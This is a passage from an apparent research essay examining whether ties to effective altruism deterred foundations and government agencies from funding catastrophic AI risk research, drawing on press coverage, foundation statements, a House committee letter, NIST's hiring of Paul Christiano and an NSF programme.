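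The closest evidence on donors is a short note in that post from people raising money for effective altruist organisations. A couple of significant donors had become more cautious about funding movement-building, a few others were giving more to fill the gap left by FTX, and most had hardly changed. The note's author's best guess was that fundraising for particular causes had barely suffered. This is some evidence against the idea that FTX made AI safety unfundable, but these donors were already giving to the movement, and the claim is about funders who had stayed out of it.

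### Politico and the Horizon fellows

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. According to the article, Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. American law allows non-profits to pay for staff in this way, and other groups, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also do so.

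The critics quoted in the article made three charges. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest in Open Philanthropy's links to AI companies. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, suspected the arrangement was meant to hide who was paying. Only Skaggs's charge had much to do with concealing effective altruism, and he also mentioned the AI companies.

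Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy, did not place fellows in particular congressional offices and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. He said Horizon was by then independent of Open Philanthropy, but did not answer when Politico asked how much of its money still came from there. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said his organisation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that many of its grantees in AI policy did not share its concern about catastrophe.

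An August 2022 document found by the reporter partly undercuts the reply about screening. In it, Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that candidates need not hold any particular worldview. On balance, the article shows a funder trying to bring its concerns into government through people it found congenial, as foundations of every kind do. Venkatasubramanian himself compared the network to the one that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had built in Washington. He objected to rich donors placing people in government, and presumably would have done so even if the donors and fellows had no connection to effective altruism.

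Politico also reports that in April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher it calls a well-known effective altruist, emailed a proposal for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a conventional funder. He asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND later said this was because the proposal was not yet final. So some people at Omidyar were in contact with the field's policy advocates six months before the article appeared. The email does not show whether they knew of Alstott's ties to the movement or cared about them.

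The story changed as others repeated it. Four days later Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", although Politico had taken much of its information about the fellows from Horizon's public website. The newsletter left out Horizon's name and all of the replies. It also never mentioned effective altruism, and presented the affair as another case of Silicon Valley lobbying, alongside figures for what Apple and Amazon spend. A foundation president who learned of the affair from this newsletter would have come away wary of the technology industry but would have learned nothing about effective altruism.

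### OpenAI, the White House and the Pentagon

A month later, on 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, it agreed to take him back. Two of the four directors who removed him had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner worked at CSET and had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of an effective altruist charity. Many commentators concluded that the movement had tried to stop a company from building AI too fast. The board said it had dismissed Altman because he had not been consistently candid with it, and Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in between, denied that the directors had acted over a specific disagreement about safety. Still, the commentators' simple account spread widely, and anyone who believed it would have seen effective altruists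 as unreliable partners in an institution.

Before 2025, most of the public criticism had come from the left or from academics, but that year it became a theme of the American right. David Sacks cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt's research against the field's donors. In October he accused Anthropic, an AI company with many effective altruists among its early staff and investors, of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it.

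The attacks became official in September 2026, when the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). The article also quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who complained of the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and his under secretary for research, Emil Michael, who called its ideology "dangerous". The administration opposed new rules on AI, and attacking an unfamiliar movement was a way to discredit the people asking for them. Effective altruists are an easy target. A 2024 survey of the movement found that 70 percent leaned left, about 69 percent were men and 75 percent were white.

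A government attack poses a different kind of risk to an American foundation than an embarrassing article does, because a hostile administration can investigate the foundation or threaten its tax status. A cautious board might avoid a cause that officials have singled out by name. But this risk did not exist between 2015 and 2023, when the funding pattern we are trying to explain took shape. Politicians of both parties were then hiring Horizon fellows. If conventional foundations begin to avoid the field now, we should not use that to explain their earlier decisions.

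### Keeping a distance from the name

Many people in the field responded to FTX's collapse by distancing themselves from the movement. "EA-adjacent" became a common self-description, including among some who would have called themselves effective altruists before November 2022. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it somewhat outdated, though her husband, Holden Karnofsky, used to run Open Philanthropy.

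People who avoid the label give several reasons besides fear of scandal. Some felt let down by the movement's leaders. Others disagree with its prevailing views on AI, particularly on whether anyone should build very advanced systems, or think a label makes them look less objective. Some had never liked labels, and in Britain many people in the field were already avoiding this one before 2020. Their caution shows that they believe the name can do harm, but it is weak evidence that funders agree. People close to a scandal tend to overestimate how much others think about it, and the surveys suggest that most outsiders hardly thought about this one.

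Horizon and CSET kept their distance by stressing their independence. A CSET spokeswoman told Politico that Open Philanthropy was still CSET's largest donor, but that CSET had complete discretion over its research and recommendations. Horizon had by then removed the wording about candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interests. These steps could reassure a congressional office or a new donor, but critics like Skaggs could also call them concealment.

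Open Philanthropy's change of name in November 2025 is the most prominent case and the hardest to interpret. The organisation presented its new name, Coefficient Giving, as marking a shift from working mainly for Good Ventures to helping many more donors. It did not present the change as a break with effective altruism. A grantmaker seeking donors might also want to shed an awkward reputation. But the old name did not include the words "effective altruism", and only 4 percent of Americans in the 2025 survey by Rethink Priorities said they had heard of Open Philanthropy, compared with 59 percent for the Gates Foundation. It therefore had little reputation to shed among the general public, though other foundations probably knew the name better.

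### Scientists from outside the movement

As the effective altruism label lost its appeal, concern about catastrophic AI risk gained supporters who did not need the label. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, began to warn publicly in 2023 that advanced AI might escape human control. Hinton left Google that May to speak freely. Both men had made their careers long before effective altruism existed. On 30 May they signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Noema's sceptical essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* acknowledges that some of the field's top experts signed the statement.

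After May 2023, a foundation could justify a grant by pointing to two of the most cited scientists in the world, without accepting longtermism or reading LessWrong. This weakens the deterrence claim for those years, because a funder who liked the research and disliked only its sponsors had respectable grounds for supporting it. It doesn't bear on earlier years, when funders had far fewer such grounds.

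Their support did not immediately separate the subject from the movement. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, had received a large grant from Open Philanthropy a few months earlier, and Politico stressed this in its account of the network. A suspicious reader could therefore attribute even Hinton's signature to the movement's money. That would be unfair, since he had nothing to gain from the grant, but a foundation worried about appearances still has to consider that reading.

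By 2025 some effective altruists thought that the research had outgrown their movement. MacAskill wrote in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that, with the rise of a separate AI safety movement, some people saw effective altruism as a "legacy movement" that would fade away. He disagreed, and wanted it to take up neglected questions such as the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of power. A sociology paper presented in August 2026, *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, maps who collaborates with whom in AI safety research. Its abstract describes a field held together by people with ties to both universities and companies, and does not mention effective altruism. Its researchers chose which publications to include, and Ahmed and her colleagues chose their own starting point, so the two accounts differ partly because they drew on different material.

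Public fear of AI catastrophe has long extended beyond people who know of effective altruism. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. In the most recent count, from early 2025, only 1 or 2 percent of Americans knew what effective altruism was.

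## What have conventional foundations said and done?

No conventional foundation seems to have said publicly that it refused to fund research on catastrophic AI risk because of the link with effective altruism, and no applicant seems to have published a rejection that gave this reason. The obvious foundations to check are Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar, Hewlett, Knight, Rockefeller, Open Society, Mozilla, Sloan and McGovern, which have all funded work on AI. Of these, only MacArthur, Omidyar and Mozilla appear to have said much about catastrophic risk, and the reasons they gave for putting their money elsewhere did not include effective altruism.

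We should not read too much into this silence, because applicants have good reasons to keep quiet. In February 2023 the European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from 14 foundations, asked the groups it supports about their finances. The fund's *Who’s funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) explains that the fund promised not to share the answers even with those foundations, because its grantees feared that talking openly about fundraising would lose them grants. Two-thirds of these groups already had money from at least one of the foundations. An AI safety organisation that suspected a foundation of disliking its links with effective altruism would have had even more reason to say nothing.

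### A European fund's complaint

The same review, published in June 2023, seems to contain the only passage in which a conventional funder connects catastrophic AI risk with effective altruism. The fund's staff wrote that a "flood of Silicon Valley money" had gone into the movement and its longtermist worldview, and that this had helped drive talk of existential risk from AI. They added that foundations built on new technology fortunes tended to take more direction from their founders and to have fewer governance mechanisms. With a few exceptions, such as Omidyar, these newer foundations had had little to do with Europe's older ones.

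The fund was concerned about the effect on policy. It cited the Future of Life Institute, which had just organised an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The institute attended many of the same European policy meetings as the fund's grantees, and the fund's staff feared that officials would mistake its well-publicised position for the view of civil society as a whole. A funder with this concern would probably not want to share a project with Open Philanthropy. But the fund named Elon Musk as the donor behind the institute, and its objection to rich technologists buying influence over policy would apply equally to those with no interest in effective altruism. The fund also did not report that anyone had refused a grant.

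The rest of the review gives more support to the rival explanations. A researcher interviewed 11 European foundations that had not joined the fund about what held them back from work on AI. Some faced legal or institutional constraints, some were averse to risk, and some thought their staff or trustees lacked the expertise. A trustee of one foundation had taken an interest in AI and paid towards two conferences, but the foundation was unlikely to go further because the subject seemed "too complicated" and "too technical". At another, a programme manager wanted to fund work on AI and extremism among young immigrants, but the leadership did not want to "dilute" the foundation's existing work.

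These foundations were hesitant to address AI's effects on democracy and human rights, a subject with no link to effective altruism. A board that finds disinformation too technical is unlikely to find alignment research easier. Risk aversion is the only listed reason that could include concern about reputation, and it is unclear from the review what kind of risk the foundations meant. However, the interviewer was not asking about research on extinction, so interviewees had little reason to mention the movement.

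According to the fund, a foundation usually takes up technology because one person there, a trustee or a programme manager, argues for it. If the same is true of catastrophic risk, many foundations may never have made a decision about the field because nobody there wanted to argue for it. Effective altruism could still have mattered, since a dislike of the movement might have stopped the one person who would otherwise have spoken up.

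### Doubts about the risk and about who is warning of it

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, has come closest to disputing the evidence. Its blog post *A Third Way on AI*, written the week after the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, contrasts AI's present risks with "longer-term, more speculative risks". It praises an American executive order for exploring the speculative risks, and does not dismiss them. Its main complaint is that some people were using the fear of extinction to propose shutting down open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download, inspect and alter.

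This is a disagreement over policy, which the five rival explanations do not cover. Many people who worry about catastrophe want to restrict the release of powerful models, because nobody can withdraw a model once others have copied it. Mozilla, which built Firefox on open source and regards openness as part of its mission, would have opposed such restrictions whoever funded the research behind them. The disagreement gives Mozilla a reason to avoid some AI governance groups, but not researchers who study how models work internally, many of whom depend on open models.

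Eric Sears directs MacArthur's programme on technology in the public interest. In *Navigating the Rise of Advanced AI with Governance*, an essay written after the European Union agreed its AI Act in December 2023, Sears placed warnings of existential risk among the "ideological positions" surrounding the technology. Sears had in mind leaders in Silicon Valley and the AI field who were eagerly building the technology and hoping to profit from it.

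Sears was complaining about people who sell AI while warning that it could kill everyone. This fits the explanation based on ties to AI companies better than the version of the deterrence claim in which funders saw the field as one movement's project, although the word "ideological" fits that version. Sears did not name effective altruism, even though the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman had put it in the headlines weeks or months earlier. An official writing on a foundation's own website might have thought it rude to name the movement.

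In the essay, Sears expected MacArthur to fund more work on AI governance, including new work on how AI affects geopolitics and global governance. Researchers on catastrophic risk also study these subjects, so an applicant who wrote about international agreements on AI might have had a chance of funding. Sears also said that MacArthur would work with like-minded funders and give a central place to the communities most at risk of harm. A proposal about a danger to everyone would be harder to fit to that priority.

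### Present harms first

Most of the stated reasons concern harms that AI is already causing. In *Mozilla’s Mark Surman on what worries him about AI* (Matsakis, 2023), the president of the Mozilla Foundation said that the imbalance between people's interests and those of the platforms worried him "much more than the fear of god-like AI". Surman accepted that AI systems would be powerful, but he was concerned that a few companies would control them.

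Some of the groups that foundations support take a similar view. AlgorithmWatch, a civil-society organisation that the European AI & Society Fund counts among the field's anchors, sets out its position in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously, but thinks superintelligence gets too much attention while highly capable models already need governing. Foundations with technology programmes learn about the subject largely from grantees like AlgorithmWatch. These grantees would lose attention, and perhaps money, if funders turned to catastrophic risks.

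Omidyar's emphasis changed in autumn 2023. In September, Omidyar Network's *Bending Generative AI’s Trajectory Toward a Responsible Technology Future* (2023) called on philanthropy to steer AI away from "both current and extreme harms", and listed bioweapons alongside bias, disinformation and lost jobs. It warned that people had only two or three years before the models became too sophisticated to audit or inspect, and many AI safety researchers would have agreed. In December, Axios' *Scoop* (2023) reported that Omidyar was investing $30 million to prioritise immediate risks over existential ones.

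Although the upheaval at OpenAI fell between those dates, which might suggest a connection with effective altruism, Omidyar gave other reasons. A spokesperson mentioned highly concentrated AI markets and a Congress that was still learning about the subject. Omidyar had also commissioned focus groups that autumn, whose members wanted "racial bias, deepfakes and protecting IP" to come before existential risk. So few Americans knew of effective altruism that the groups cannot have been reacting to it, unless the organisers recruited very unusual people. But Omidyar decided what to ask the groups and whether to follow their advice, and the groups may have confirmed a preference its staff already held.

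Some of the $30 million went to work that resembles AI safety research. Omidyar funded Humane Intelligence to test AI systems, including by red-teaming, or trying to make a system misbehave. It also funded the Collective Intelligence Project to hold "AI Alignment Assemblies", public forums on what people want from AI. So the field's methods and vocabulary did not deter Omidyar, at least when applicants were concerned with present harms or public participation.

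Mozilla's advice to other funders would lead most of them away from catastrophic risk, although it includes no argument against funding work on it. In *Trustworthy AI Funding Principles*, Alotta, Byrd and colleagues (2023) tell foundations to begin from their own values, to look for links between AI and the social justice causes they already support, and to treat the people whom AI affects as the experts. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so a foundation that took this last principle literally would find no experts on the subject. Alotta, Byrd and colleagues also recommend investing for the long term, but one of the Mozilla directors they quote is thinking of the next five or ten years, while longtermists mean a far longer period.

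The reasons sort as follows.

| Funder | Stated or implied reason | Mentions EA? | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| European AI & Society Fund | Silicon Valley money promotes talk of existential risk and crowds out other voices | Yes | Dislike of rich donors' influence on policy |
| Mozilla, November 2023 | Long-term risks are more speculative, and fear of them threatens open source | No | Doubt about the evidence; disagreement over policy |
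| MacArthur | Technology leaders warn of existential risk from products they sell | No | Distrust of AI companies; present harms first |
| Mozilla, May 2023 | A few companies have too much power | No | Present harms first |
| Omidyar | The public wants action on immediate harms | No | Present harms first |

Most of these foundations' missions would have led them to prefer work on present harms whatever they thought of the people who study catastrophic risk. The preference could also conceal a dislike of those people, given how bitterly they and AI ethics researchers had come to argue. The foundations' statements don't let us tell which. But none of the foundations mentioned crowding out either, for example by saying that Open Philanthropy already had the subject covered. If their silence is evidence against deterrence, it is also evidence against crowding out.

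Effective altruism was also missing from some of the coverage that foundation staff were most likely to read. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023) appeared eight months after FTX collapsed. It grouped Open Philanthropy with Elon Musk as "A.I. skeptics among the tech elite" and reported that Open Philanthropy had provided most of the support for the Center for AI Safety, but it did not mention effective altruism. The newspaper's long February 2025 article on the history of AI philanthropy did not mention it either. Two articles are a small sample, and programme officers could have read about the connection in Politico. Still, academics who wrote about AI safety in these years emphasised the link with effective altruism far more than the foundations' trade newspaper did.

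### Where the foundations' AI money went

Conventional foundations had money for AI, some of them early on. The table lists some of their larger or better-known commitments. The amounts come from The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Axios, Alotta and colleagues, the Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* and the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*.

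| Date | Funders | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2022 | Omidyar's Luminate, Reid Hoffman, Knight, Hewlett | $26M | Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative at Harvard and MIT |
| From 2019 | Mozilla | About $20M a year by 2023 | "Trustworthy AI" |
| 2021 | MacArthur, Ford, Kapor, Open Society, Rockefeller | $3.7M | Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute |
| 2021 | McGovern | $40M | Helping non-profits to use AI and data |
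| May 2023 | Knight | $30M | Institute for ethical technology at Georgetown |
| November 2023 | Ten foundations | Over $200M | Democracy, public benefit, workers, accountability, international rules |
| December 2023 | Omidyar | $30M | Immediate risks of generative AI |
| October 2025 | Ten foundations, as Humanity AI | $500M over five years | Democracy, education, culture, work, security |

Several of these choices came before effective altruism was notorious. In January 2017, Sears (2017) explained in *Understanding the Public Interest Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that MacArthur wanted to understand a technology that could support or replace human decisions in many areas of life. FTX did not yet exist, and Open Philanthropy had only recently made its case for a larger AI programme. The MacArthur official whom the European AI & Society Fund interviewed said the main push by American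 foundations began at about the same time. Fear of scandal therefore can't explain why the foundations chose fairness and accountability as their subjects. Distaste for the movement's ideas could in principle explain it, since critics had been attacking those ideas since 2013, but there is no sign that the foundations considered research on catastrophe in 2017 and turned it down.

A second push came in 2020, when police killings of African Americans led several foundations to fund work on racial bias in AI. The MacArthur official said that hardly any new funders had appeared since then, and that interest in bias was already receding by 2023. So AI ethics also had trouble attracting new foundations, although it had no connection with effective altruism and dealt with visible harms. This makes it more plausible that catastrophic risk research would have struggled to attract foundations whoever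 had sponsored it.

By the time ChatGPT appeared, the foundations that funded work on AI already had programme staff, trusted grantees and settled ideas about what the problem was. Most of their later money went to the same kinds of work. Six of the ten foundations in the 2023 pledge also joined Humanity AI two years later: Ford, MacArthur, Kapor, Mozilla, Omidyar and Packard. The people who had decided in 2017 or 2019 what AI philanthropy was for could leave out catastrophic risk in 2023 by continuing their existing work, without needing a reason to avoid it.

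Money on this scale could have changed who paid for AI safety. Humanity AI's commitment averages $100 million a year, about three times the extra giving that would have reduced Open Philanthropy's share to half between 2017 and 2023. But some of the announced sums include less new money than they appear to. When the Ford Foundation announced the 2023 pledge, it gave "ongoing work" as examples, and Axios described Omidyar's $30 million as the first payment from that pledge, so the two rows overlap. Humanity AI's members also make many of their grants separately, and each has to work in only one of the five areas.

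Nothing in either coalition's priorities explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. The 2023 pledge included "interpretability", AI safety researchers' term for working out what happens inside a model, but the projects described under that heading dealt with bias, accountability and monopoly. The pledge also made international rules a priority. Humanity AI made security one of its five areas and acknowledged public worries about national security, but its examples of security were driverless cars and automated loan decisions. An AI safety group could have written a proposal to fit, but it would have had to read the category more broadly than the funders described it.

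The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) described Humanity AI as an attempt to reduce the influence of the technology's wealthy developers. This aim might have attracted some people who fear AI catastrophe, since many of them also want outside control over the companies. It would have displeased others who work closely with AI companies or used to work for them.

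Humanity AI announced its first pooled grants in May 2026. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists $500,000 each for nine organisations and $3 million for a programme to discuss AI with communities in public libraries. Another $10 million was for an open call later in the year. MacArthur separately committed $10 million to support the same initiative, according to its *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*. The nine recipients include the Pulitzer Center, which trains journalists to report on AI, and TechEquity, which works on the technology industry's economic harms. The Council on Foreign Relations and the Partnership on AI probably come nearest to catastrophic-risk governance, but their grant descriptions mention neither extinction nor loss of control.

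Gebru's institute was another of the nine. Ford and MacArthur were supporting it in 2021, before she and Émile Torres published their attack on effective altruism, and they wanted research on AI's harms to marginalised groups. Their support doesn't imply any opinion about effective altruists, though an AI safety researcher might reasonably expect little sympathy from a foundation that takes advice from Gebru, one of the movement's harshest critics.

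Other philanthropists spent their AI money on applying the technology. Vilas Dhar, the president of the McGovern Foundation, called himself "an incredible optimist" about AI's ability to improve human welfare. In July 2025 the Gates Foundation and Ballmer Group were among the funders of a $1 billion, 15-year plan to build AI tools for public defenders, social workers and others who help people in trouble. A foundation that sees AI chiefly as a tool for its existing work has no obvious reason to pay for research on its dangers, whether present or future.

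### Conventional funders who did support the field

In 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research across academic disciplines, awarded the University of Cambridge £10 million for a Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. This was several times what the whole field of catastrophic AI risk research spent that year, though the trust spread the money over about a decade and the centre also studied nearer-term problems, such as transparency. Its first academic director, the philosopher Huw Price, had earlier founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, and Jaan Tallinn, a leading AI safety donor. The Templeton World Charity Foundation supported the older centre's research on extreme technological risks. So two conventional funders backed people who worried openly about catastrophe and had ties to Tallinn.

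Both grants went to Cambridge, and the Leverhulme centre had a neutral name. The Hewlett Foundation's support for CSET, at Georgetown, followed the same pattern. The university and the neutral name may have reassured funders who were wary of being associated with effective altruism. But a university also provides peer review, financial controls and staff with recognised qualifications, which matter to any foundation that can't judge the research itself. Templeton's grant is a better test of whether the name mattered, because the recipient had "existential risk" in its title. There was no scandal to fear in 2015, so the Cambridge grants are little evidence of whether fear of scandal deterred funders.

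Other examples date from after FTX collapsed. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, largely to develop tests for dangerous capabilities in advanced models. The McGovern and Packard foundations contributed, alongside the four companies, Eric Schmidt and Tallinn. About a week later, Packard joined the ten-foundation pledge on AI in the public interest. It evidently did not think it had to choose between the two camps, and it was not deterred by the word "safety" or Tallinn's involvement. But the announcement did not say how much each donor gave, and since the total was so small, Packard's share can't have been large by its own standards.

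Omidyar went further. Its chief executive led a group of philanthropies that invested in Anthropic in 2024, according to the Milken Institute's profile *Mike Kubzansky*. Anthropic had ties to effective altruism, was not backed by a university, and was openly concerned about catastrophe. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Omidyar bought its stake explicitly to maintain the company's ethical commitments. A funder that feared association with effective altruism would probably not have done this less than two years after FTX failed.

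But a stake in a fast-growing company may earn a profit and gives the owner at least a little influence, whereas a grant to a small research group offers neither. Omidyar's fortune comes from eBay, so its staff may also find technologists easier to deal with than Ford's or Mellon's would. Its support for EleutherAI, which has a budget of under $3 million a year and studies how AI systems reach their decisions, is a better guide to how it treats research. EleutherAI was not part of a university either, and it began as a group of independent researchers and hobbyists on an online chat server.

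## Did government funders treat the association as a problem?

Government agencies leave a better record of their reasons than foundations do, because they publish their calls for proposals and answer to legislators. The American and British records seem to contain only one reported case before 2025 of agency staff objecting to someone's ties to effective altruism. They objected to a hire, not a grant, and their superiors made the appointment anyway. The best-known complaint about funding, a letter from members of Congress in December 2023, concerned the quality of the research and the lack of an open competition for grants.

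Most of this evidence dates from 2023 or later, because governments seem to have put little money into the field before then. We can use it to test whether the association deterred public funders once they were interested, but not to explain why their interest came so late.

### The House Science Committee's letter

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave new work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. A planned AI Safety Institute at NIST would write guidance on AI risks and pay outside researchers to study them.

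Six members of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director about those payments on 14 December. They were the Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and the leading Republican and Democrat on each of two subcommittees. Their main criticism, as quoted in *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, was that AI safety findings were "often self-referential" and had not benefited from revision after expert criticism. They also saw significant disagreement within the field about its scope and definitions, and warned that good tests of language models' trustworthiness could take years to develop. They asked NIST to award the money transparently, hold grantees to the standards of other federal research, and brief the committee on its plans.

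Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* quotes some harsher passages, including a charge that AI safety groups "hide behind secrecy". In a footnote, the members cited a RAND report on the biosecurity risks of advanced AI models as a worrying example of work without academic peer review. RAND's spokeswoman, Erin Dick, disputed this in an updated version of the article, reposted as *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), saying the report had gone through RAND's usual quality checks, including peer review. Both sides could be right, because RAND organises the reviews of its own reports, whereas a journal's reviewers answer to an outside editor. The secrecy is also partly defensible. Someone who studies whether a chatbot could help make a biological weapon has good reason to hold back details, but outsiders then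 can't check the result.

Lucas's spokeswoman, Heather Vaughan, said the complaint about competition arose after NIST officials told committee staff on 2 November that they intended to give AI safety grants to two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice. She said the officials did not mention the plan at a public session on 17 November or when they briefed congressional staff on 11 December. The six members wrote three days later. Legislators could have objected to all of this without knowing about effective altruism.

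### How effective altruism entered the story

The letter does not mention effective altruism or name the two groups. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* focused on transparency and scientific method and did not mention the movement or RAND's plans. Politico did report a link to the movement. Two anonymous sources, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company, told its reporter that RAND was one of the intended grantees. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and Politico counted RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, among the effective altruists.

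The same two sources said that committee members and staff were concerned about RAND's link with Open Philanthropy and its growing focus on existential risk. This is the only evidence that the committee held the association against RAND, and it is second-hand. Vaughan would not confirm that RAND was one of the groups, and Lofgren's spokesman declined to comment. The policy specialist also worked for a company that might have had its own views on who should advise the government on testing AI.

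The policy specialist explained the committee's concern in terms of evidence, telling Politico that the committee was "truly dedicated to measurement science" and that people who worked on existential risk had no benchmarks. So even a source who thought the link with Open Philanthropy mattered gave a reason that would apply equally to researchers with no connection to the organization.

The committee had also heard testimony from RAND's leader, Matheny, in June 2023 (Matheny 2023, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). This is weak evidence, because a committee may invite a witness whom it would not want an agency to fund, and Politico's article about Open Philanthropy's fellows in Congress appeared only afterwards. Still, it makes it less likely that the members thought a link to the movement made someone unfit to advise on AI.

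### Could the two objections be the same?

The members' requests are a better guide to their motives than the anonymous sources. RAND could have met every request by entering an open competition and submitting its work to a journal, while keeping Open Philanthropy's money. If the members had thought the money itself disqualified RAND, a competition would not have solved the problem, and they would have had reason to ask NIST about its grantees' other donors. The letter therefore supports weak evidence as the explanation much more directly than it supports the deterrence claim.

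But the two explanations can be hard to separate. The members complained about a community as well as its findings, and many in that community published on the movement's own forums, which makes research look self-referential. If this deterred funders, the link with the movement would have cost the field money by shaping how people did the research, even if no funder cared about the name.

The association could also affect how people weigh the evidence. A congressional aide who can't check a study of bioweapons has to judge it partly by who wrote it and who paid for it. An aide who distrusted effective altruists would probably want more proof from them than from a national laboratory. Complaining about peer review would also give anyone who disliked the movement a respectable way to oppose its grantees.

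Critics of the field quickly took up the letter. Data & Society's *Response to RFI Related to NIST’s Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) cites it in arguing that AI safety methods were contested and lacked scientific validity. The research institute, which works on technology's social effects, wanted NIST to develop methods that were empirically sound and protected people's rights. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-founder of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, told Politico that the letter suggested Congress was noticing "ideological and political perspectives wrapped up in scientific language". By early 2024, someone who followed the subject through the press could easily have confused Chowdhury's claim about ideology with the members' claim about method.

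NIST told Politico that it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions. Neither NIST nor RAND seems to have said publicly what became of the planned partnership, so we can't count it as a grant lost to any of these objections. Congress still supported the institute. In March 2024 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, announced that NIST would receive up to $10 million to establish it.

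### Paul Christiano's appointment

On the day of Schumer's announcement, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to a senior post there. Christiano, an alignment researcher, had worked at OpenAI and helped develop a standard method of training language models on people's judgments of their answers. The staff reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would damage the institute's objectivity and integrity.

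The stated objection in this case was the association itself. VentureBeat's report relies on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation", and it did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave. The sources also complained about the process. One said that NIST had rushed the hiring through without anyone knowing, and the appointment reportedly came directly from the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. Staff at a technical agency might resent a cabinet secretary choosing their colleague, whatever that person believed.

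Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, gave VentureBeat a more mixed view. He considered Christiano "extremely qualified" to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as Biden's order had told NIST to do. But he also sympathised with scientists who were used to careful measurement and now had to evaluate "hypothetical risks". If that was their main objection, it was close to the House committee's. The dispute may have been about what counts as science, though people described it in terms of Christiano's ties to the movement.

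Raimondo appointed Christiano as head of AI safety in April. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* quotes Raimondo defending the new leadership team as "the best in their fields". No resignations seem to have become public. Some officials probably considered the association a liability, but it did not stop the government from hiring Christiano. We can't tell whether the episode made NIST more cautious about later grants to groups with similar ties.

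### The National Science Foundation took the money

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran a programme jointly with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and put both donors' names and logos at the top of its public call for proposals. The call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), is dated 27 February 2023, less than four months after FTX collapsed. If NSF officials had feared that the association would cause a scandal, they could have delayed the programme or asked to keep the donors' names off it.

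NSF planned to spend $20 million, half in fiscal 2023 and half in fiscal 2024, on about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. The deadlines were in May 2023 and January 2024. Open Philanthropy lists a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. If that was its whole contribution, taxpayers were to supply three-quarters of the planned total.

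NSF took some precautions against conflicts of interest. It barred employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from taking part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support. Proposals had to go through NSF's standard merit review, and applicants had to give rigorous evidence for any claim that a system was safe. The House members asked NIST for much the same protections later that year.

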